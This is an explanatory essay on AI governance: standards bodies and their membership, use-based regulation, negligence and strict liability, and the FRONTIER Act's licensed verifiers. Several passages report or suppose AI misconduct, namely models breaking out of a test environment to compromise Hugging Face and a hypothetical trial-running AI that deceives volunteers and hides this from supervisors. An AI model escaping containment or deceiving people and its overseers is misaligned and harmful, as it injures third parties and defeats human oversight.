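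Standards bodies aim for consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important interest and which does not require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo show that if civil society groups held 15% of the seats and most of them objected, the other 85% could still in theory declare consensus after a genuine effort to resolve the dispute. The finished standard costs 199 Swiss francs, or about $250.

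ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework after several rounds of public consultation. The framework is free and voluntary, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists the traits of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security and fairness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) noted that the framework does not point to specific evaluations, because NIST wanted it to suit every technology and use. NIST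 has since added "profiles" for particular settings, including generative AI. Mueller and Yoo complain that Americans often treat the framework as a complete solution, when it is at most a first step.

Standards for testing a product can be very detailed. The US federal standard for child car seats, which is binding, runs to more than 18,000 words and fixes the temperature at which testers must wash the dummy's clothes (71 to 82 °C). This detail allows two laboratories testing the same seat to get the same result. AI has a few documents like this, such as a 2023 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for testing the robustness of image-recognition services. The consortium MLCommons also develops AI safety benchmarks.

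Suppose a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate trains a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for assessing such risks and recording its decisions. It does not measure how much the model helps a novice or set a limit on that help. A testing standard would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, whether testers switch off the safeguards, and a pass mark. The pass mark is the hardest to set because it requires deciding how much risk to accept.

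The EU has insisted on this difference. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the workplace, to run a quality management system. An expert on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that large US companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to fill that role (*Bias baked in*, 2025). In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because "risk" has a different meaning for ISO than in the Act. The Commission's checklist for standards also calls for reproducible tests, and for requirements about the product instead of the company's competence or resources.

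European committees wrote their own standard, EN 18286, which became the first the Commission cited in support of the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It too concerns quality management, so even in the EU, the first AI standard with legal effect under the Act covers how a provider runs its business.

### Safety as a research problem

Many engineers regard safety as a research problem first. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a rule written now can only require today's imperfect methods. Developers would spend money complying with the rule instead of looking for better methods, and the public would feel safer than it is.

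Internet history gives this argument some support. In the 1980s ISO designed a full set of network protocols in advance, with the backing of many governments. They were too complicated and lost to the protocols of the IETF, which asked engineers to show working implementations before it approved a standard. Mueller and Yoo conclude from this that standards should follow practice. They quote NIST's warning that a standard written ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". NIST lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the subjects that still need foundational work.

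James Davenport leads the European standards committee's working group on data. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he explains why his colleagues did not write a standard for the provision that lets developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias where this is "strictly necessary". The provision is a permission, so nobody has to comply with it. The committee also found too little earlier work to build on and did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

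This is a good argument against a statute that prescribes a particular test or training method. It is much weaker against the laws in California and New York, because a company can report an incident or publish its safety framework without settled science. It also counts against technical standards, because a committee cannot write a reliable test for something nobody can measure. Mueller and Yoo admit that waiting for proven methods may expose the public to avoidable dangers, and they leave the timing open. The history is also awkward for them, since ISO, whose protocols lost, is now a leading author of AI standards.

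If Dobbe is right that safety also depends on the people and institutions around AI models, research on the models alone would not be enough. Management standards at least address those people, which may be the best reason to have them before good tests exist.

### Political choices inside technical terms

In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, law professor Solow-Niederman (2024) uses examples from the EU, China and the United States to argue that standards are not a neutral way around disputes about values. People write standards inside particular institutions, under political and economic pressure, and make choices about values as they write. Acknowledging this makes standards less appealing, because they are supposed to offer a single best formula that everyone can copy. If the formula reflects one group's priorities, others have a reason to refuse it.

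The European dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 fits her argument well. ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, so adopting ISO's seemingly technical definition would have determined whose losses counted. One expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies inappropriately balance people's rights against profit. Nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee until the European committee had to apply it to a law.

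In China the state has traditionally had a heavy hand in setting standards, though the Ada Lovelace Institute observed in 2023 that industry's role was growing. Mueller and Yoo cite a *Wall Street Journal* report about a leadership election at 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards. The election involved someone from Huawei, and representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to prove that they had voted for the preferred candidate. However, the European Council on Foreign Relations, in *The tech standards that shape the future*, judges that China has largely played by the rules and that the West still dominates international bodies. It adds that companies widely adopt a standard only if it offers them real advantages, which limits how far any government can spread its preferences.

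American standards are political too. The Clipper Chip failed as engineering, but it also reflected a decision that the police should be able to read encrypted messages. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. These edits change what counts as a risk, and no new measurement prompted them.

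Mueller and Yoo agree that a benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination is acceptable, but they argue that people can negotiate such judgements through an open standards process. These judgements are also less of a problem for catastrophic risk than for fairness, because people with very different politics can agree on whether a model gave a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, even if they disagree about the pass mark.

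Governments may still want to control the result. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) write that the EU has strong reasons to delegate detailed rules to private bodies, but that the rules are too politically charged for it to give up control. They find that the Commission has many ways to steer these bodies, but that using them may damage the legitimacy of European standards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* already accuses the Commission of pressing ahead with European standards without first checking which international ones would suffice.

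### Who sits on the committees

The best evidence on capture comes from Europe, where standards can have legal effect and a campaign group has tried to count the people writing them. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. They publish no list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names and employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and similar sites and found 143 people whose own profiles or colleagues' posts linked them to the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, or 55% in total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

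The European Commission, however, cites a March 2025 questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group sent to members. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

Neither figure is reliable. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the LinkedIn sample covers less than half. Consultants also have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave no response rate. Consultants may explain much of the gap. If the 24 in the sample had called themselves independent, the corporate share would have fallen from 55% to 38%, so both figures could describe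 the same committee.

The national committees, which decide how each country votes, look less balanced. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society holds two of the 89 British seats and about 4% of the French ones.

A seat does not guarantee influence, either. One officer told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people on a national committee follow the work and at most five write the text. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. Another expert described hearing similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then realising they all had the same line manager. The four organisations that EU law recognises as representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment receive public money to take part but cannot vote. Some still have influence. The small-business group,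 for example, leads the working group on risk and quality management.

Mueller and Yoo reply that lobbying also distorts public rules, citing a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. The comparison is fair, but legislators vote under their own names and can lose elections, while the public cannot find out who sits on JTC 21.

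Supporters of technical standards also argue that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things, which should prevent one firm from dominating. These divisions help less when firms share an interest in weak requirements. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

Defenders of standards also propose changing how standards bodies work, such as by requiring consensus within each group of participants, paying for weaker groups to attend and managing conflicts of interest. These reforms seem sensible, but the major AI standards bodies have mostly not adopted them. Conflicts of interest are the hardest to deal with. The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 because they would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

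The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 is a useful test of Mueller and Yoo's claim that capture is manageable. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and also served as the European committee's editor on the subject, but the attempt to adopt it wholesale failed after a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year. Opponents could compare the text with a statute, and the Commission could refuse to cite it. Mueller and Yoo would have governments enforce commitments and police unfair conduct, with formal regulation as a backstop. Under that arrangement, nobody would have had the same power to reject the document. Their claim therefore holds up best where a public authority reviews the result, which is closer to the European system than to the one they recommend.

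Secrecy remains a problem in the development of EU standards for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions. The inquiry ended in November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record that accompanies the European Commission's reply (2026). The Ombudsman still asked the Commission to be more open, according to the title of the announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

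### Why a company would follow a voluntary standard

Some standards need no enforcement because a product that ignores them will not work with other products. Safety standards mostly lack this advantage, and Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some impose costs without quickly benefiting the company. The ITU found in 2025 that few firms had adopted formal AI standards and that many relied on quicker, unofficial industry frameworks.

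Part of Mueller and Yoo's reply is that existing law already gives companies reasons to be careful. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants must still obey discrimination law, and a developer sued for negligence has a stronger defence if it followed a recognised standard. These incentives work for ordinary harms but work badly for a catastrophe, where the damage may exceed everything the developer owns.

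They also expect a public backlash against companies that abandon an inclusive standards body for a lenient one. A backlash would require the public to notice, but few people will pay 199 francs to compare one management standard with another, and the important differences may lie in how a term is defined.

Supporters of technical standards are most persuasive when they point to the threat of regulation. Companies have a reason to adopt strict standards early if they expect lawmakers to step in when voluntary efforts fail, and Mueller and Yoo cite economic research on corporate environmental policy that supports this. But the threat has to be credible, and the federal government disclaims mandatory licensing and opposes state AI laws, so for now the pressure comes mainly from the states. Illinois's audit requirement has probably done more than any voluntary scheme to make large developers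 want an agreed standard for auditing AI, since they will have to pay for the audits from 2028.

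## The case for regulating uses and relying on courts

Disclosure laws and management standards both set rules for developers before anyone is hurt. Some people who accept that AI can do serious harm think policy should intervene elsewhere. One group would regulate how people use models, not how developers build them. Another would let developers build as they like but make them pay for the damage. Many people combine the two ideas, but they disagree about whether a developer should be responsible for what other people do with its model.

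### Regulating applications instead of models

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Coursera and teaches at Stanford, argued for regulating uses in a 2024 TIME op-ed against California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed soon afterwards. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, because the benefit or harm almost always comes from the application. A motor maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with its product, so holding it liable would put it in an impossible position.

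Ng had distinguished AI technology from its applications a year earlier, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. A model being tested in a company's data centre, with no outside users, is a technology. It becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Regulators can then decide which outcomes they want, such as safe medical devices and fair lending software.

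Ng also compares a compute threshold to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons lab. He would instead put heavier duties on applications that are riskier or reach more people, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face more duties than a research project with 100 users. He supports mandatory transparency for the largest platforms, so he does not oppose all binding law.

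Ng is confident in this approach largely because he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. In the Senate statement he estimated the odds of an AI system causing human extinction within 100 years by multiplying three rough probabilities: less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping people out, less than 1 in 100 that other AI systems fail to stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means. The product is less than 1 in 10 million. Ng offered this to illustrate the method, and the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If each step were ten times likelier, the answer would be less than 1 in 10,000. The steps may not be independent either, since a system able to acquire such means might also be good at avoiding detection.

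### Safety depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) by looking at how misuse works. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary request to read a document, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

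Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse must lie outside the model, at the points where attackers try to do damage. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites already stop much phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. For biological weapons, authorities can restrict dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

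Legal scholars Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. One general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants. These uses raise different concerns, so a rule for the model has to ignore the details that make each one risky. It must rely on features that all uses share, such as the amount of training computation, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate use cases and their effects, and use technical measures sparingly.

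As an alternative, Narayanan and Kapoor propose building *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and helping defenders adopt AI. They expect these measures to be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. They are more cautious about releasing open models widely, which they think would strengthen society if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

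California's SB 53 already requires several things on this list, so their practical disagreement with supporters of disclosure laws is smaller than the difference in outlook suggests. But they do oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to use licences or bans on open models to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation works partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that restrictions might delay rivals by only a few months. Governments would then need ever stricter controls to keep the policy working.

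Supporters of regulating uses cite encryption as a precedent. The US government used export controls to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This argument is weakest on who will pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that Washington's investment in resilience has been underwhelming. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money from better cyber defences. That could happen, but leaving models unrestricted would not by itself fund hospital security. Delaying access to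 a model by a few months also helps a hospital more if it uses the time to fix its systems.

### The White House's line between development and use

In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed using the same distinction to divide power between the federal government and the states. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws against developers and users, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Congress would not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing agencies would oversee applications in their own sectors, with help from industry-led standards.

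The recommendations would protect the use of AI as well as its development. States could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Ng, by contrast, wants careful regulation of risky applications, which can include AI doing a job that a person could lawfully do. The administration also left a gap at the federal level. It asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but did not ask it to give anyone the power to act on what those agencies learn.

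That gap mattered within weeks. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April, the White House intervened in the release without any specific authority to block a deployment, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Officials who had recommended leaving development alone were now very concerned about one developer's model before anyone had misused it.

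### Harm without a user

Use-based rules have the most trouble with harms that involve no user. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, they were still a technology by Ng's definition, since the company was only testing them. They had no customers, and nobody had asked them to attack the site. US computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in intentionally, so a prosecutor would struggle to find someone to charge. Lawmakers could regulate testing as a use, but they would then be regulating development.

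Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. The term refers to an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less critical ones, so a dangerous system would fail early. The July breakouts partly support this view, because the misbehaviour appeared during testing and the companies could respond. But Hugging Face had already been attacked by then. Tests protect the public only if the developer runs them in a way that keeps the system from reaching the public.

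Rules on users also fail to stop some misuse. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Nguyen recounts Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against roughly thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers were breaking the law, but American police had little prospect of arresting them. The developer was the party able to see the pattern and cut off access. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. That seems sensible, but it places a duty on the company that runs the model rather than the person who misuses it.

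Others think regulating uses alone is hopeless for a tool with so many uses. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model and that chasing individual applications would be a losing game of whac-a-mole, according to openparliament.ca. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more moderately that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting. The evidence fits this position better than either extreme. Email filters are a better defence against phishing than safeguards in the model, for example, but only the developer can stop its own unreleased model from escaping.

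### Negligence and the tugboats without radios

Courts don't have to choose between regulating models and regulating uses, because a lawsuit starts from an injury and works back to whoever caused it. Most claims for accidental injury rely on *negligence*. The injured person must prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions, that failure caused the injury, and the injury is a loss that the law recognises. A developer that took reasonable precautions is therefore not liable for negligence, even if its model did terrible damage.

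The second of these points brings technical standards back into the law. The classic American case concerns the T.J. Hooper, one of two tugs towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not yet supply them, so a court that judged care by industry custom might have excused the tugs. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the tugs at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but never settles the question, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

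*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that voluntary standards already carry legal force through tort law because US courts look at reasonable practice and not merely common practice. For example, a standards body might publish a test for whether a model helps novices make nerve agents. If a developer skips the test and someone uses its model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can cite the test as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. Even a developer whose model passed could lose if the victims showed that the test was too weak and that a better precaution was available at modest cost.

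The case also shows the limits of negligence law. Working radio receivers were available and cheap, so the court could name what the tug owners should have bought. Nobody can yet name a device that makes a very capable AI model reliably safe. Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current law a claimant cannot simply argue that the developer should not have released the model. Similarly, after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A developer that runs all the usual tests is therefore unlikely to be liable when someone gets round its safeguards, even if its engineers expected them to fail.

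### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes a different rule for such cases, *strict liability*, under which a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay a neighbour hit by the debris, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay for its bites. Weil argues that courts should also apply it to the creation of powerful systems that their makers do not understand. The claimant would still have to prove that the system caused the harm.

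Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives two main reasons for strict liability. A developer that pays only when it falls below accepted practice has little reason to invent anything safer, whereas one that pays for all the harm it causes gains from every safety improvement. Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply, because they do not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Weil responds to the complaint that it would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only where the expected harm is comparable to the expected benefit, and there society should want developers to slow down. If AI has wider benefits that developers cannot charge for, governments can subsidise those directly.

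Ng's motor maker is the natural counterexample, since it cannot stop people from using its motors in bombs. Weil answers that AI developers can do something about misuse. Any gun that works for home defence can also be used to kill someone unlawfully, but AI developers are working on safeguards that block harmful uses and leave useful ones. This argument is convincing for models that developers host, because they can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. It is less convincing for open models, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot see how the models are used.

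### A developer that cannot pay

Even under strict liability, a developer can lose no more than it owns, which can make a worthwhile safeguard look like a waste of money. In an invented example, a developer has $2 billion and a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A new safeguard would halve that chance and cost $50 million a year. It would prevent $250 million a year in expected damage, but reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $1 million.

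| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to the public | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Expected loss to the developer | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The safeguard's benefit to the public is five times its cost, but the developer would spend $50 million to save $1 million, so it would refuse to adopt the safeguard even if it were certain to lose every lawsuit.

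Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Insurers, with their own money at risk, could refuse to cover a reckless release. In the example, the safeguard pays for itself once the developer and its insurers together stand to lose $100 billion, because removing a 0.05% chance of that loss is worth $50 million. Finding that much coverage would be hard, and Weil accepts that no plausible policy could pay for the largest catastrophes. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone or stopped the courts from working.

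### Charging for near misses

Weil's solution is to make defendants pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts already award *punitive damages* on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. He would extend them to cases where an AI system causes a small harm in a way that reveals a risk of a much larger one.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it has trouble finding volunteers, it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 in harm to each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so the 100 victims each receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

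The threat works in advance only if near misses are fairly common. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the model built by the developer with $2 billion would cause about one near miss a year, and an award of $500 million each time would match the public's expected loss. If there are only ten for every catastrophe, the model would cause one near miss in a century, and each award would have to be $50 billion, which is 25 times what the company owns. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

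US law would also have to change. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. The clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution. Weil thinks state courts have the power to revise the rules on malice and recklessness, but that legislatures are more likely to do so. The constitutional limit is harder to change because Congress cannot override it by statute.

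Juries would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute. If the jury in the drug case had put the probability at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, compared with $20 billion at 2%. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on estimating risk, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. The reply is fair, but a regulator can require a sensible precaution without putting a dollar figure on the risk.

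Near-miss damages could also lead a developer to prevent small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

### Causation and the search for evidence

Proving who caused the harm will often be harder than proving how large it was. In Weil's example, Meta publishes the weights of a Llama model, which helps Chinese developers catch up. That pushes OpenAI to release a system too quickly, and the system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay, though its decision raised the risk. Lawsuits also do little about election interference, where no individual has suffered an injury that a court can compensate. Even a claimant who wins may collect nothing if the developer is foreign and has no assets in the country.

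Liability may also discourage developers from learning about their own models, because a test that finds a dangerous skill creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed this incentive in *red teaming*, the practice of attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. A developer that finds a form of misuse it cannot prevent has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a harmful tool, so it would rather not find out. Strict liability reduces the problem, because developers are liable even for dangers they did not know about, but punitive damages based on estimated risk could bring it back.

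Legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan has become more critical of relying on the courts. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave lawsuits a useful but secondary role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. They suggested learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. Weil objected that a cap helps compensate victims but removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for AI lawsuits but concludes that liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He especially worries that society relies on developers to discover the risks, and he wants government or neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

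### Lawsuits and bills so far

The best-known injury suits concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI service. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

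These cases suit existing law much better than a catastrophe would. The families can point to specific design choices, such as weak age checks or a failure to end conversations about self-harm, and a large company can pay the damages. Causation is still disputed, as it often is with suicide. Neither case tests whether a developer is liable when a stranger uses its model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

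American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over tools that professionals such as doctors use, provided the developers publish how the models work and where they fail. That condition might also weaken developers' incentive to avoid learning about their models' flaws. The European Commission decided in 2025 to abandon a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove.

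The March 2026 recommendations would limit the lawsuits on which Weil's argument most depends. Under them, Congress would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The law firm Proskauer reads this as breaking the chain of liability between developer and user without giving developers full immunity, because states would keep their general laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, released two days earlier, mostly shared the administration's priorities but differed on developer liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

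Much would depend on what counts as the third party's conduct. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines this grey area. When a criminal gets past a weak safeguard and uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal commits the attack, but the developer is responsible for the safeguard. If Congress protected the developer in that case, the hospital's patients could sue only the attacker, and the developer would have no financial reason to build a stronger safeguard.

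## Laws that set the goal and leave the testing to licensed verifiers

A legislature can decide how safe an AI model must be without writing the tests itself. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed one way to do this, called *regulatory markets*. A government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each developer buys the services of one of these regulators, which then supervises the developer directly with its own methods, such as risk-assessment software or a complaints procedure. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

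The regulators compete for customers, but Hadfield and Clark do not want them to compete on how well they achieve the public goal, because a developer could then pick the laxest. The government therefore has to hold them all to the same outcome, which requires knowing which ones fall short. It could compare crash records for self-driving cars, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes, and most objections to using this model for frontier AI stem from that problem.

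The scheme still offers the expertise and speed that Mueller and Yoo claim for private standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that a private regulator could also tailor its services to the goals of different governments, which would not have to agree on one set of rules. They acknowledge that the model will not work in all circumstances. In 2024 it won the support of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry.

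### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The fullest attempt to write this idea into American law is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Congress had not passed it by early December. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

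| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
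| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers some developers that are exempt from the heavier duties of California's SB 53. A company that earns $100 million a year but has spent $2 billion on AI, for example, would fall in the Act's middle tier. The top tier also requires high revenue, so a developer that spent $12 billion over three years and earned $4 billion would not need a verifier.

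A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and review the thresholds every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. This is odd because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

### Two kinds of check

The bill separates an audit from what it calls an assessment. Suppose a developer's framework says engineers will test each model on 100 questions about making nerve agents. The yearly auditor checks whether they ran the test, much as auditors will in Illinois from 2028. The verifier also has to judge whether 100 questions are enough, and whether the company's safeguards and monitoring are adequate. The verifier's work covers models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

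A developer could not satisfy the bill just by keeping weak promises, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The verifier's judgement adds a further check, which works as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, listing any deficiencies and recommending corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
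3. The verifier has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to say so in a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another verifier's findings can be reproduced.

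A developer that skips one of these steps faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation lasts, so a year without a verifier could cost $365 million. But refusing to make the recommended corrections is not among the violations that carry a penalty. A developer could reply on time that it intended to change nothing, receive a damning opinion from the verifier, and still not be fined. The Under Secretary might close this gap through rules, because the bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase appears in a passage about supervising verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers can only advise and report, so they are weaker than the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

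Verifiers also need to know what to look for. Developers must give them unredacted records and access to staff on request, but an outsider might not know to request a document it has never heard of. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. This is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the bill has no equivalent of SB 53's protection for employees who lose their jobs after giving a warning.

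### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wants to become a verifier must submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Because applicants propose their own methods, two licensed verifiers could use quite different ones.

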